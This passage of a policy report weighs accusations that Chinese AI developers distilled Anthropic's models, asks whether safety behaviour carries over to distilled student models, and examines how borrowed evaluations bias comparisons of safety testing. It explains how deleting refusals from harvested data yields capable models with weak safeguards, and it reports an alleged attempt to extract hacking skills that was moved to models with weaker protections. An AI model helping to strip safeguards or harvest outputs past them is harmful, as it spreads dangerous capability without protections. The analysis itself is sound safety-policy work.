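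Three US security agencies made similar accusations on September 8, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. This may not be independent confirmation, because Anthropic shares some of its findings with the authorities. China's foreign ministry called the claims unfounded (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

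The accused companies have said less. In June Alibaba hadn't answered a request for comment from *Global Times*, a Chinese state-owned newspaper. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who saw the allegations as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Anthropic later accused SenseTime as well.

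In July a White House adviser accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to make Kimi K3. The most specific rebuttal came from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who replied that Fable went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, adds that several AI experts objected to the lack of evidence.

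Xian has a point about Fable, even though the Future of Life Institute dates its first, brief release to June. But most of what Anthropic has described Moonshot doing involved Anthropic's older Opus models, and the dates Xian cites don't rebut that. Some of the experts also argued that copyright doesn't protect a model's outputs. That matters in court, but it doesn't affect whether a student model can learn from a teacher model.

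Anthropic competes with all these companies and supports export controls on chips, which it says the campaigns help to justify. Its detailed account makes it believable that Chinese developers used Claude on a large scale, but is much weaker evidence of how many months of progress they gained. The coming year may offer better evidence, because Anthropic reported in October that new protections had left distillers with 90% to 99% less data to harvest. If Chinese models now fall further behind, distillation may have mattered a lot, though tighter chip supplies could produce the same result.

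### Does safe behaviour transfer with capability?

According to Anthropic, a student model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges it learns from contain little about those subjects, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything. Anthropic also says that Claude's safeguards don't transfer to the student. The company has an interest in both claims, so independent tests would be valuable.

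The claim about safeguards is partly true because some safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests and monitoring of suspicious accounts, operate outside the model, and a student can't learn them from the model's answers. A student that saw many examples of Claude declining to help with a weapon might learn to decline too. But requests about programming seldom lead to refusals, and a developer can delete the few that occur. Unless the developer deliberately keeps or adds examples of refusals, its model will probably gain much of Claude's ability but little of its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

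The weak safeguards of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are consistent with this account but don't prove it, because their developers may have put little effort into refusals regardless of what they trained the models on.

A leader's safeguards can still limit what a student learns. Anthropic alleges that Z.ai, before releasing GLM-5.3, tried to extract hacking skills from Fable and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai then allegedly turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, whose protections it thought were weaker. That would fit The Decoder's explanation for Kimi K3's poor hacking scores. General reasoning may improve a student's performance across all tasks, while a specialised skill such as writing exploits still depends on practice.

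If the allegation is true, it also makes Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3's hacking ability was a surprise less credible. A company that sets out to collect answers to hacking challenges has good reason to plan its cyber tests before it sees the results.

### What trailing developers can't borrow

Leaders publish their easier tests more readily than their most informative ones. McCaslin and colleagues found that developers often use private tests with little documentation, or change public tests without clearly explaining how. When OpenAI tested o3, for instance, it changed ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. A trailing developer that downloads the public version gets the easier test. DeepSeek-R1-0528's uneven scores on laboratory questions showed that the difference can be large.

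Some of this secrecy is sensible, because publishing the details of a biology test could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave out such details but show them to an independent body, which can vouch for the work in the published report. Readers can then trust the result more, but other developers still don't get the test.

Test results for one model are also weak evidence about another. Two models with the same general score may have been trained differently and be good at different things. A student model distilled from a teacher that a leader has cleared may still have had extra training in a dangerous subject, and its developer may publish the weights. The developer can use the teacher's results to decide where to look, but they can't replace a test of the student.

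Leaders may also never have tested for the dangers of the kind of system a trailing developer builds. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, with some specialised models as exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computing power to train as GPT-3, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. They also predict that smaller companies will specialise to avoid competing with the leaders. A developer that does so has more reason to test for dangers in its own field, since the leaders' lists may not cover them.

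### Which way the comparison errs

Borrowed knowledge can raise or lower a trailing developer's testing, and the two effects distort the comparison in opposite directions.

Suppose a developer with weak ties to the safety community would need $2 million to write a set of biology tests, but would spend at most $200,000. On its own, it would run no tests. Public question sets reduce the cost to $50,000, so it runs them and scores 3 on some scale of testing. A developer with strong ties, at the same distance from the frontier, scores 8. The gap is 5 points, but it would have been 8 without the public tests. If those tests exist only because of the safety community, the comparison understates the community's effect by 3 points. If half of the weakly tied developer's testing would have happened anyway, because people outside the community would have written similar tests, the error is 1.5 points.

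Now suppose a weakly tied developer would score 5 if it judged its model by itself. It scores only 1 because it relies on a leader's reassuring published result for a similar model. The strongly tied developer again scores 8. The gap is 7 points, when it would have been 3 if the leader had published nothing, so ties look more influential than they are.

When both things happen at once, the error is

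s − r,

where s is the testing that leaders' findings replace and r is the testing that borrowed material adds, counting only findings and material that ties produced. A positive result means that the comparison overstates the effect of ties. In the two examples, s − r is −3 and +4.

The balance probably changes over time. A trailing developer can cite leaders' findings in place of its own test only while those findings are reassuring. In biology, reassuring findings about the newest models became rare after mid-2025, though a trailing developer could still cite findings about older models. Meanwhile, the number of public tests kept growing. In 2026, borrowed knowledge therefore probably makes ties look less influential in biology than they are. In automated AI research, leading models stayed below the thresholds for longer, so borrowed knowledge could still make ties look more influential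 than they are.

Distillation tends to make analysts overstate the effect of ties. A developer that would have reached an ECI score of 140 by itself might reach 150 by training on a leader's outputs, before it has hired anyone to run dangerous-capability tests. An analyst who compares it with a strongly tied developer at 150 will find a large gap in testing and may attribute all of it to ties, when part of it exists because capability grew faster than the staff and routines that normally grow with it. That doesn't excuse the missing tests, since the model is as capable as its score suggests, however the developer built it.

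An analyst can reduce these errors by recording where each test came from and asking developers that skipped a test what they relied on instead. Comparing dates also helps, because a developer can't have relied on results that came out after its own release.
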